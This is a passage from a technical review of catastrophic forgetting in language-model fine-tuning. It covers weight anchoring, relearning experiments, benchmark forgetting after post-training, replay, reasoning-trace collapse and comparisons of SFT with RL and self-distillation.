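If the representations disappear because the weights drift, holding the weights in place should preserve the representations. Luo and colleagues added a small pull toward the pretrained weights at every step, and the weights stopped drifting away. With a strong enough pull, the probes still identified the hidden symbols almost perfectly at the end of the run, while a weak pull only delayed the disappearance of the representations.

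Weight decay, which is common in language-model training, applies the same kind of pull toward zero and so has the opposite effect. It shrinks each weight by a fraction ηλ per step, where λ is the strength of the decay, and moves the weights far from their pretrained values after about 1/(ηλ) steps. For a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that is about 100,000 steps. When 1/(ηλ) was fewer steps than noise took, the representations disappeared sooner, and stronger decay made them disappear even sooner.

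Neither pull changed how quickly deleted rules disappeared from the output. Suppressing a rule requires only a small change to the weights, which the training signal can maintain against the pull. Kirkpatrick and colleagues faced a much harder case with shuffled digits, where an equal penalty on every weight kept the network from learning the second task properly. A developer who wants to preserve a skill could use the pull toward the pretrained weights.

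### Relearning the deleted rules

An earlier study with artificial grammars, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), had found that a little retraining on pretraining data revives a capability that seems lost. Luo and colleagues tested how far into fine-tuning this remains true. They took models from different points in fine-tuning, retrained them on the full grammar and measured how long the deleted rules took to return to 45% of the output, compared with 50% in the full grammar.

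After suppression but before the representations changed, the network relearned rules at the upper three levels faster than an untrained network learned them, and the advantage was largest at the root. By the end of fine-tuning, only rules at the root kept this advantage, while those at the other levels took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. These timings come from a single run.

Relearning speed was an imperfect measure of what the model had retained. Relearning began to slow while probe accuracy was still near perfect, because fine-tuning kept lowering the probability of the deleted rules and retraining had to reverse that first. The problem was extreme at the bottom level, which an untrained network learns in very few steps, so a fine-tuned network always took longer, even when its representations were intact. A tester relying on relearning speed alone would have wrongly concluded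 that the bottom-level rules were gone.

### English with French, English with Turkish

The bilingual model that stopped writing French had about 34 million weights. Luo and colleagues made its training text by machine-translating every sentence of English and French web documents into the other language, then choosing at random which version of each sentence to keep. The model trained on this text for 100,000 steps and then on English alone for another 100,000. Natural language has no complete set of rules to check the output against, so the measures were rougher. A simple classifier identified the language of each sentence the model wrote. To test the representations, the researchers compared the activations for a normal sentence with those for the same sentence with its middle words shuffled. If the two sets of activations become alike, the network no longer encodes much about word order.

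The model had largely stopped producing French well before step 100. Its internal representations of normal and shuffled French sentences began to grow similar only after about that step, when French context also became less useful for predicting the English sentence that followed. In another test, the researchers replaced the context with unrelated sentences in the same language. Early in fine-tuning, losing the real context hurt the model's predictions about as much in French as in English. After the representations changed, losing the French context made almost no difference, a result close to that of a model never trained on French.

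Relearning became slower at around the same time. A model taken from step 100 recovered its French almost immediately when it trained on bilingual text again. Models from step 1,000 onwards needed far more training, almost as much as a model that had only trained on English. The English-only model also learned French faster than an untrained network did, so much of the late models' remaining head start probably came from English.

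The pattern was similar when the researchers fine-tuned on French and removed English, and when they trained without weight decay. It also held for English and Turkish, which have very different syntax, so the result does not seem to depend on the languages being closely related.

The safe period was short, though. A hundred steps at this batch size is about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the number used in pretraining, and many fine-tuning runs last longer. It is also unclear whether noise was the cause here. Luo and colleagues report only one fine-tuning learning rate for the bilingual models, and over so few steps, consistent gradients from the English data could have caused some of the damage.

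In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate η for models with 6 million weights that learned English and then Spanish. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed loss on Spanish grew as 1/η, as it did for suppression in the artificial grammar. Lower rates reduced forgetting of English, but with diminishing returns. This would be expected if lowering the rate removes the damage from noise but not the effect of the average gradient. But they measured forgetting by the loss on English text, so the result does not show what happened to the representations.

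The largest models in Luo and colleagues' study were two open code models, the versions of Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned both on Python files rewritten to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, so that the other styles served as the deleted rules. In these models, the separation between output and representations appeared only in limited cases. Both models are small by current standards, so it is unclear how far the result extends to deployed models.

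### When the new data brings new rules

Most of these experiments only narrowed the old data, whereas developers usually fine-tune a model to teach it something. In a further test, Luo and colleagues redrew all the rules at one level of the grammar and left the other levels alone. When they redrew the root's rules, the loss settled at about the value expected of a model that knows only the three levels below. When they redrew the bottom level, the model guessed roughly at random. In each case the model then relearned the grammar level by level, which took longer the lower the change was. The researchers measured representations only with sentences from the new grammar, so this test can't show whether the model had lost the old rules or had only stopped applying them.

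Learning new material also takes up capacity. Marek and colleagues found that a 6-million-weight model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could not improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, even when they penalised changes to its English predictions. A model of the same size pretrained on 20 tokens per weight had spare capacity and could learn Spanish without getting worse at English. The experiments with the restricted grammar could not reveal this kind of loss because the grammar gave the model no new rules to store. Those experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, and Luo and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to later work.

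## Benchmark scores before and after post-training

The grammar and bilingual experiments used small models and data that the researchers controlled. Developers start from much larger models and often train them in several stages on data they don't publish. The usual way to look for forgetting in such models is to run the same benchmarks before and after a stage of training.

Harmon and colleagues compared benchmark scores before and after post-training for nearly 30 pairs of publicly released models with up to 32 billion weights. They split 12 benchmarks into about 100 smaller tests and sorted these into nine categories. In each category, they counted the correct answers lost (forgetting) and gained (backward transfer), correcting for lucky guesses. They also estimated the most that a model could forget, which is the share of questions it can answer without guessing. For a model with accuracy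 a on questions with k options, that share is (ka − 1)/(k − 1).

They compared three kinds of training. Some models had further pretraining on code or mathematics. Others had instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The rest learned from reasoning traces, in which a model writes out its working before it answers. These results are typical, apart from the last row, which is the worst case:

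| Training and resulting model | Knowledge | Maths | Logic | All categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code pretraining, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 6.0 / 5.4 | 7.4 / 3.2 | 9.5 / 9.7 | 7.6 / 6.2 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.0 / 7.5 | 4.2 / 19.0 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 8.2 / 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning, Qwen2.5 32B | 15.3 / 7.7 | 4.5 / 15.9 | 4.6 / 9.0 | 6.7 / 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 / 10.8 | 7.3 / 19.3 | 10.9 / 17.0 | 10.8 / 11.4 |
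| Reasoning, from a base model, QwQ 32B | 13.2 / 9.0 | 1.5 / 22.5 | 2.8 / 11.8 | 5.4 / 10.3 |
| Reasoning, small dataset, s1.1 7B | 5.7 / 13.1 | 6.6 / 11.5 | 7.2 / 13.8 | 7.7 / 9.1 |
| Reasoning, large maths dataset, OpenMath2 8B | 33.8 / 2.8 | 17.1 / 6.9 | 24.2 / 6.0 | 28.8 / 4.2 |

*Forgetting / backward transfer, as a percentage of questions. "B" stands for billions of weights, and a base model has had only pretraining.*

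After instruction tuning and most reasoning training, models gained far more correct maths answers than they lost. Overall forgetting was usually between 3% and 13%. Average scores would have hidden much of this forgetting. Instruction tuning changed about 15% of the 32-billion-weight Qwen model's answers, but the share it answered correctly rose by only two percentage points. Harmon and colleagues pooled supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning because forgetting looked similar after both, though the models also differed in many other ways.

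The knowledge column is weak evidence that post-training makes models forget facts. The category combines general-knowledge questions with reading comprehension and a test of counting objects. A much broader set of 19 subjects, including history, law and geography, shows less forgetting. On these subjects, the Qwen2.5 models lost 5% to 9% of answers through instruction tuning and gained nearly as many. Harmon and colleagues also grouped tests that showed similar trends, which tends to make the categories look more different.

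### How the test affects the result

The large maths gains from instruction tuning are partly due to differences in how the models were tested. Base models were given worked examples in the prompt, while tuned models were given only instructions. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that supplies seven of the nine maths tests, base models also had to answer immediately, while tuned models could reason first. The s1.1 models avoid these differences because they started from instruction-tuned models that were tested with the same prompt, and the 7-billion-weight version still gained 11.5% of the maths answers.

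Some of the measured forgetting is also noise, because the models' outputs are partly random and their answers to the same question may differ between runs. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, gives a rough idea of the size of this noise. Harmon and colleagues think its training left it largely unchanged, yet they measured 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. The noise is probably larger for weaker models, which guess more often.

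Answer format probably explains much of the worst results. OpenMath2's developers trained it on mathematics, yet the estimated share of maths questions it knew fell from 30.5% to 15.0%. The training seems unlikely to have erased half of the model's mathematical knowledge. Like the programming model described earlier, models trained to reason about code often put their answers inside Python programs. They also gave numbers where the scorer required a letter. Harmon and colleagues warn that these models' results depend heavily on how the scorer extracts the answer.

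### Merging the old and new models

If post-training moves the weights too far, averaging the old and new weights might recover some of what was lost. Harmon and colleagues tested this on three 7-billion-weight models. It worked well for OpenThinker, a reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-Instruct. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-Instruct scored about 73% on the liberal-arts questions and 65% on the maths. OpenThinker scored 59% and 72%, and the better of two merges scored 73% and 70%, so merging reversed the liberal-arts loss and kept most of the gain in maths.

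The other merges went badly, so developers can't yet rely on merging to undo forgetting. Models made by merging OpenThinker3 with the same original model lost between 26% and 34% of the MMLU answers and often repeated words without ever answering. Merges of the base Qwen2.5 with its code version mostly lost more answers than they gained. Harmon and colleagues suggest that the weights had drifted too far apart, and note that earlier successes often merged eight or more models instead of two.

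### Does forgetting grow with model size?

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* that larger models forget more. They trained models on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text and writing a headline, with no access to data from earlier tasks. After each task they retested the model's general abilities. Their forgetting score is the percentage fall from the original benchmark score, averaged over the five retests. For BLOOMZ, a family of multilingual models, the forgetting score on MMLU was 9.5% for the model with 1.1 billion weights and 18.4% for the one with 7.1 billion.

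Luo, Yang and colleagues suggest that the larger models forgot more because they started from higher scores, and their data support this. On MMLU, the smallest model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the largest from 33.1% to 25.6%, so both ended near the 25% expected from guessing. Dividing the drop by the original score doesn't correct for the different starting points, because guessing alone would account for most of the original score.

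The reading comprehension questions also have four options, so guessing would average 25%. The models stayed above that level, which makes the comparison more informative. The smallest model lost 81% of its advantage over guessing, and the largest lost 66%. On the reasoning tests, where guessing would average about 37%, there is no clear trend with model size. The evidence that larger models forget more is therefore weaker than the evidence that these models forgot a lot.

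A similar adjustment makes the trend in Harmon and colleagues' results clearer. Total forgetting after code pretraining was 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% for Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, which shows little pattern. As a share of what each model knew, forgetting fell steadily with model size, from 13% to 9%. After instruction tuning, the share fell with size from 17% to 9%.

The two studies still differ on how severe forgetting is. BLOOMZ lost nearly all of its advantage on MMLU, whereas most of the newer models lost a small part of theirs. The difference in measures can't explain this, because counting the answers that went from right to wrong usually shows more forgetting than comparing average scores. The training data is a more likely cause. Luo, Yang and colleagues trained on one narrow task at a time, while developers usually mix many kinds of data. Harmon and colleagues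 also saw less forgetting in the OpenThinker models, which had a broad mix of data, than in models trained only on code reasoning.

Broad instruction training beforehand may also reduce forgetting. Luo, Yang and colleagues compared LLaMA with Alpaca, a version already fine-tuned on 52,000 general instructions. After both models were trained on the five tasks, LLaMA's MMLU score had fallen from 37.3% to 24.1%, and Alpaca's from 39.3% to 29.9%. But BLOOMZ, also instruction-tuned, had a higher forgetting score than its base model, although it finished slightly ahead on all three groups of tests.

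Large losses also occur in newer models and after shorter sequences of tasks. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning cut general capability scores by 33.2 percentage points on average. Its tests included understanding several languages and following extra instructions, such as answering only in lowercase, which multiple-choice questions mostly miss.

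Training on a small dataset can also cause forgetting. Harmon and colleagues found only 2.6% forgetting in a 32-billion-weight model trained on LIMO, a small set of reasoning problems. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, also trained on LIMO, scored lower in nearly every subject of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For one Llama model, the drop ranged from about 0.1% in business to 12% in engineering. Among the s1.1 models, forgetting was also lower at the larger size, with 3.9% at 32 billion weights compared with 7.7% at 7 billion.

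### Learning rate

Some of the variation between studies may come from the learning rate. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B at a range of learning rates for two passes over the data. Higher rates sometimes produced larger gains on the new task but also caused substantial losses in earlier abilities. In tests on Qwen2.5 models, settings that damaged one earlier ability usually damaged others too, so a developer could detect that the rate is too high by running just a few old benchmarks.

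Marek and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on Spanish forgot less English at lower learning rates. They trained every model to the same loss on Spanish, so the models with lower rates didn't forget less just because they had learned less, as could happen if all the models trained for the same time. A high learning rate in pretraining also reduced forgetting, even though all the models began fine-tuning with the same loss on English. Marek and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that high rates lead to flatter minima, where changing the weights raises the loss less.

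### Longer pretraining and spare capacity

Longer pretraining usually makes a model better, but it can also make the model harder to fine-tune without forgetting. The 6-million-weight model that couldn't get better at Spanish without getting worse at English had trained on 100 billion tokens. Marek and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. They cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so this one would hold only 1.5 to 3 megabytes.

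To test this, they pretrained models of that size on different amounts of English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish while penalizing changes to their English predictions, varying the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. A strong penalty reduced the forgetting, but the models with the longest pretraining then failed to reach the target within 100 passes over the data.

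Longer pretraining also gives a model more to forget, which could explain part of that result. A second comparison controlled for this by using models of different sizes that had all reached the same pretraining loss. The larger models forgot less, and spare capacity is a good explanation for the difference.

It is harder to say when this limit starts to matter for deployed models. Marek and colleagues note that developers sometimes train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, far more than the 17,000 in their own most extreme case. But their study used tiny models and measured forgetting of English by the loss on ordinary text, so it is unknown how many benchmark answers a larger model would lose.

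### Replay with text the model writes itself

Replay means mixing old data, or data like it, into new training. Developers who fine-tune someone else's model usually don't have its pretraining data, but a language model can write a substitute. Marek and colleagues generate text from a frozen copy of the old model and minimise

loss on the new data + λ × loss on the replayed text.

The replay loss can be the ordinary next-token loss or the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions. On text that the old model wrote, both losses push the weights in the same direction on average. The KL divergence is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of every possible next token instead of using only the token that the old model wrote.

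In a small demonstration, a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When it also trained on examples it had generated before each new task, the forgetting disappeared.

Marek and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They generated replay text by prompting the model with only the start-of-document marker. Although the model had been instruction-tuned, the text resembled pretraining data, including the starts of research abstracts and Python programs. With the KL penalty on this text, the model learned Verilog and kept almost all of its accuracy on three general benchmarks. Text from another model's pretraining data worked equally well.

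Replaying the other model's data with the next-token loss caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that this loss forced the model to learn a new body of text in addition to Verilog. The KL penalty only trains the model to keep its old predictions, so it depends less on where the text came from.

Replay also allows faster training, because it prevents much of the forgetting that high learning rates otherwise cause. But it can't add capacity. In the two-weight model from the theory section, replaying A while training on B leads to the one pair of weights that solves both tasks. A third task would usually need different weights, and then no amount of replay could make the model solve all three. Similarly, when a language model is near saturation, a larger λ preserves more of its old predictions but makes it learn less of the new data, whether the replayed text is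 real or generated.

### When the training format removes reasoning traces

Fine-tuning can also remove one behaviour while scores go up. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 2,674 chemistry questions. The example answers included an explanation but no separate reasoning trace, as is common in fine-tuning data. They then counted how often each model produced a complete, non-empty trace on 256 problems each in chemistry, school mathematics and programming.

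One of the models, Qwen3-8B, normally formats an example without reasoning by putting an empty trace before the answer. After training in this format, its results were:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Valid traces before | Valid traces after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 28.9% | 54.1% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 95.3% | 79.5% | 98.4% | 60.2% |
| Programming | 65.6% | 67.4% | 93.8% | 92.0% |

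A developer who looked only at chemistry accuracy would think the training had gone well. Some of the gain in accuracy came from the trained model giving a usable answer more often, since the original model left 27% of its chemistry traces unfinished, with no usable answer.

Unfinished traces can also account for the fall in mathematics accuracy. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B gave a valid trace for 60.2% of the problems and answered 98.4% of those correctly. The trace was unfinished for 18.2% of the problems and empty for 21.7%. If all the unfinished responses counted as wrong, the model must have answered about 93% of the problems with an empty trace correctly. It may have skipped the reasoning mainly on easy problems, so this doesn't show that the traces were useless. The drop in accuracy closely matches the rise in unfinished traces, and there is little sign that the model got worse at mathematics.

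The format of the missing reasoning strongly affected how many traces the models kept. When Twist and colleagues left the trace out of the examples entirely, Qwen3-8B still lost all its chemistry traces but kept 96% of its mathematics traces. A Llama model trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 kept 71% of its chemistry traces when the examples contained an empty trace, but almost none when they left the trace out. Both models kept more traces with the format that was not their default.

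Excluding the empty trace from the loss, so that training no longer rewarded it, raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid traces to 81% on chemistry and nearly 100% on mathematics. However, its chemistry accuracy improved less, reaching 43% instead of 54%. Lower learning rates generally delayed the collapse but also weakened learning of the new task.

The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B probably kept its ability to reason in writing but no longer used it on chemistry questions. It never produced a valid chemistry trace, yet it still produced valid traces for 92% of the programming problems. Another model checked 100 of its surviving mathematics traces and judged 92 correct, compared with 94 before fine-tuning.

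### One score, several possible causes

Twist and colleagues could see this because the output includes the reasoning trace. Most of what a model has learned doesn't appear in its output, and a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question gives few clues about what caused it. Reading the answers by hand can catch a right answer in the wrong format, as it did for the code models. But when a model picks the wrong letter, a reader can't tell from the answer whether the model has lost the fact or still represents it and fails to use it.

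Scores also stop being informative once they reach chance. BLOOMZ scores about 25% on MMLU, which is chance level. It may only have stopped expressing its answers, or its representations may have changed too, as happened much later in the artificial-grammar experiments. Only measuring its activations or trying to recover the lost answers could help distinguish the two.

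## Experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning

The released models that Harmon and colleagues tested differed in too many ways for a fair comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used both methods to train the same model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the same questions in mathematics, chemistry or tool use (choosing the right call to a piece of software). For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT examples were correct answers written by stronger models. In RL, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. They measured forgetting as the fall in the average score on six older benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming.

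To account for differences in how much each model learned, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. At the same accuracy on the new task, the RL models had forgotten much less. Their scores on earlier tasks barely changed, while the SFT models' scores fell, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model with 7 billion weights showed the same pattern when it learned to pick up a can and was retested on drawers.

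### Distance from the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under both methods. The best predictor was the KL divergence between the base model and the fine-tuned model, measured on questions from the new task. If π₀(y | x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to question x, and π(y | x) is the same for the fine-tuned model, then

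KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average over new-task questions x of Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)].

This quantity is zero when the base and fine-tuned models give identical probabilities, and large when fine-tuning has made the base model's most likely answers very unlikely. Measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

Two models can be equally accurate at very different distances. Suppose the question is "What is half of 1?" and there are three possible answers:

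| | "0.5" | "1/2" | "2" (wrong) | Correct | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 0 |
| Model A | 72% | 24% | 4% | 96% | 0.18 |
| Model B | 24% | 72% | 4% | 96% | 0.62 |

For Model B the sum is 0.6 log(0.6/0.24) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.72) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.04), or about 0.62. Both models have learned to avoid the wrong answer, but Model B has also switched to fractions. SFT on examples that mostly use fractions would push the model towards Model B. RL rewards both notations equally, so the reward doesn't favour a switch. The last term of the sum is the same for both models and grows without limit as the probability of the wrong answer approaches zero, so some of the distance comes from becoming more accurate.

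To test how well KL divergence predicts forgetting over hundreds of runs, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network trained on images of digits and clothing. They fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones, accepting any digit of the right parity as an answer, and measured forgetting on the clothing images. The RL and SFT runs fell on a single curve of forgetting against KL, which accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Changes in the weights accounted for 34% to 58%, depending on the measure, and changes in the activations for 52% to 55%. In the language models, KL accounted for 71%.

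A high learning rate could raise both KL and forgetting, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that one causes the other. In a further test, the researchers kept SFT as the method and changed only the labels. For each digit, they calculated the correct labelling closest to the base model, which in effect preserves the base model's relative preferences among the right answers, as Model A does. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than RL. In the small network, therefore, SFT caused more forgetting than RL because of the labels normally used to train it. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know why a larger KL on the new task disrupts older knowledge.

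*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (Liang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes one way SFT can cause forgetting that RL avoids. It studies a linear model that can express each of two answers in several wordings and outputs the highest-scoring wording. If the training examples have a stronger preference among wordings of "yes" than among wordings of "no", SFT can raise the top "yes" wording above the top "no" wording on questions where "no" is right. The paper proves that SFT can therefore cause errors on an old task even when every training example is correct, while RL keeps a perfect score. However, the proof requires the model to start with no preference among wordings, and a real language model would already have such preferences.

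### Which answers the model learns from

RL differs from SFT in two ways that could matter here: the model learns from its own answers, and it also learns from wrong ones. GRPO, the RL algorithm in these experiments, generates a group of answers to each question and weights each answer by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If 16 of 64 answers are right, for example, each right answer gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 (some versions rescale these). Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two differences by training on the chemistry questions with four methods:

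| Method | Who writes the answers | Use of wrong answers | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model in training | Makes them less likely | Low |
| 1–0 REINFORCE | The model in training | Ignores them | Low |
| SFT | Another model | None in the data | High |
| SimPO | Another model | Contrasts them with right ones | High |

On the one task tested, forgetting depended on who wrote the answers and hardly at all on whether training used wrong ones. A model that learns from its own correct answers mostly makes some of its existing answers more likely. In the example above, discarding the base model's wrong answers leaves 75% "0.5" and 25% "1/2". Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this kind of filtering gives the always-correct policy (a rule for assigning probabilities to answers) that is closest to the base model, as measured by the KL divergence in the opposite direction. They also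 prove that RL converges to the closest correct policy, but the proof assumes conditions that neural networks generally don't meet.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SFT on a model's own correct answers, generated once before training, is enough to limit forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. RL again caused less forgetting than SFT on a stronger model's answers, but SFT on the model's own answers also caused a lot of forgetting. When the smallest Llama model was trained on MMLU with its own answers, its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points, compared with 28.9 points after SFT on a stronger model's answers and 0.3 points after GRPO, an RL method.

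This fits poorly with the idea that the choice of training answers explains forgetting, because filtered answers come from the correct policy closest to the base model. The model probably moved past that policy during training. Its KL divergence from the base model was 39, compared with 4 for GRPO, and repeated training on a few fixed answers can make them far more likely than they were in the distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the models matched the accuracy of ordinary SFT with little or no forgetting.

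Removing GRPO's penalty for moving away from the base model made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. A simpler RL algorithm also caused little forgetting in most cases. But on Countdown it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy by only 7.5 points, compared with 60.4 for GRPO, so it also disturbed that model much less.

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across models, methods and tasks. They pooled tasks whose KL values ranged from below 1 to above 1,000, which could hide a stronger relationship within each task. Still, the Llama model that lost 34.6 points to forgetting had a smaller KL than the one that lost 28.9, so a larger KL does not always mean more forgetting.

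### One peak or several

Chen and colleagues explain the difference using the KL divergence between the trained model's policy π and another reference point, an ideal target policy π* that has the new skill and keeps the old ones. SFT minimises the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π), and RL with a penalty for moving away from the base model minimises the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π*). The forward KL is large if the model gives low probability to anything the target does often, so minimising it spreads the model's probability over the whole target. The reverse KL is large if the model does things the target rarely does, but the model can keep it fairly low by covering only part of the target. By this reasoning, RL should forget more, because it could abandon the old skills.

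A simulation with bell curves shows when the prediction that forward KL forgets less than reverse KL fails. Old knowledge is a peak around −3, and the new task is a smaller peak around 3.5. If the model is a single bell curve that starts on the old peak, it can only learn the new task by moving away from that peak or widening. By the time its overlap with the new peak had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old one had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, so the prediction held by a small margin.

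Chen and colleagues then gave the model a second bell curve, starting at 0.5. Reverse KL moved this curve to the new peak and left the old peak largely unchanged. Forward KL stretched the second curve and then drew probability away from the old peak, reducing the overlap there by 0.12. The simulated SFT trains only on samples from the new peak, so moving probability there from the old peak can lower its loss.

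The second case is probably closer to language models, because they can do many different things. But that comparison used a learning rate of 0.15 for forward KL and 0.01 for reverse KL. At 0.01, forward KL had not reached the new peak when the run ended, so it is unclear how much it would have forgotten with more time. RL also began to forget when the second curve started further from the new peak. Its advantage may therefore depend on the model already being able to do something close to the new task.

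### A model as its own teacher

RL needs a way to score answers, and many developers only have examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, developed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) at MIT and partner institutions to learn from a model's own answers without a reward. Each training step has three parts:

1. The model, as the student, sees only the question and writes an answer.
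2. A copy of the model, as the teacher, also sees an example of a correct response. It gives its own probabilities for each next token of the student's answer.
3. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The copy uses a running average of the student's weights, so it changes slowly as the student learns.

SDFT needs a teacher that is accurate but close to the base model. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without an example in its prompt and 100% as the teacher, with one. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with ordinary SFT. When a model learned chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn, SDFT largely preserved each skill, whereas with SFT the model lost earlier skills as it learned new ones. Training the student on a fixed set of the teacher's answers worked less well than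 SDFT, so the benefit did not come from the teacher alone.

SDFT also addresses the loss of reasoning traces that Twist and colleagues found. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical answers without reasoning traces. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. With SDFT, accuracy rose to 43.7% and responses averaged 4,180 tokens.

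A small model may not learn enough from an example in the prompt to teach itself. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT for a model with 3 billion weights, but about 4 points better for one with 7 billion and 7 points better for one with 14 billion. SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT, and it struggled to train models that don't produce reasoning traces to start producing them. *iSDFT* (2026) treats SDFT as the extreme case in which the student moves all the way to the teacher, and generalises it so that the student can move only part of the way.

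### Can better settings close the gap?

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose the settings for each method by accuracy on the new task alone, which can favour a learning rate that causes unnecessary forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* revisited this comparison and the one by Chen and colleagues, changing only the learning rate and batch size for SFT. These are its results for Llama models in Chen and colleagues' set-up:

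| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

*Change in new-task accuracy / average change on other tasks, in percentage points.*

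Better SFT settings removed most of the forgetting in all four cases. With these settings, the larger model forgot no more with SFT than with GRPO, although it learned instruction following better with GRPO. The smaller model still forgot less with GRPO. The researchers did not tune GRPO, so these results may understate what RL can do.

They also compared SFT with SDFT using settings chosen for both learning and retention. The two methods performed similarly on chemistry and tool use. On bar-exam questions, SDFT gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on older tasks, whereas SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, which could reduce the tuning a developer has to do.

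A model therefore doesn't need to learn from its own answers to avoid severe forgetting, though doing so seems to make it easier. The disagreement with *RL's Razor* is harder to settle, because Shenfeld and colleagues also tried many SFT settings and still found a clear gap. They used a smaller model and, for chemistry, different example answers. The new results don't contradict the idea that KL predicts forgetting, since gentler SFT may stay closer to the base model, but *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* does not report KL.

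### From outputs to representations

Some of the forgetting in these comparisons may be a failure to produce usable answers. At the highest learning rate in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests where the model writes a full response, but by only 3 to 8 on tests with fixed options. In an extreme case reported by Chen and colleagues, judges preferred an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's conversational answers to GPT-4's 41.6% of the time before SFT on Countdown puzzles, and 0% of the time afterward. Training on arithmetic puzzles seems unlikely to have erased everything the model needed for conversation.

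A small KL divergence doesn't show that fine-tuning preserved the model's representations, because it compares only outputs, and only on questions from the new task. In the artificial-grammar experiment with the bounded loss, the model's use of deleted rules had levelled off while its representations were still changing.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared representations directly, using Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new task. They measured how well fine-tuning preserved the similarities between paragraphs whose activations were close together in the base model, on a scale where 1 means no change. RL scored 0.94 and SFT 0.56 at similar accuracy on the new task. These scores are better evidence than KL that RL changed the representations less. But like the late drop in similarity in the artificial-grammar model, the low SFT score doesn't establish that anything was erased.

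Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with either SFT or RL and compared the models' circuits, the sets of components that a model uses for a particular task. For chemistry questions, the base model's circuit had 297 attention heads (components that move information between tokens), just over half the model's total. The SFT model's circuit included about 52% of those 297 heads, and the RL model's included about 68%.

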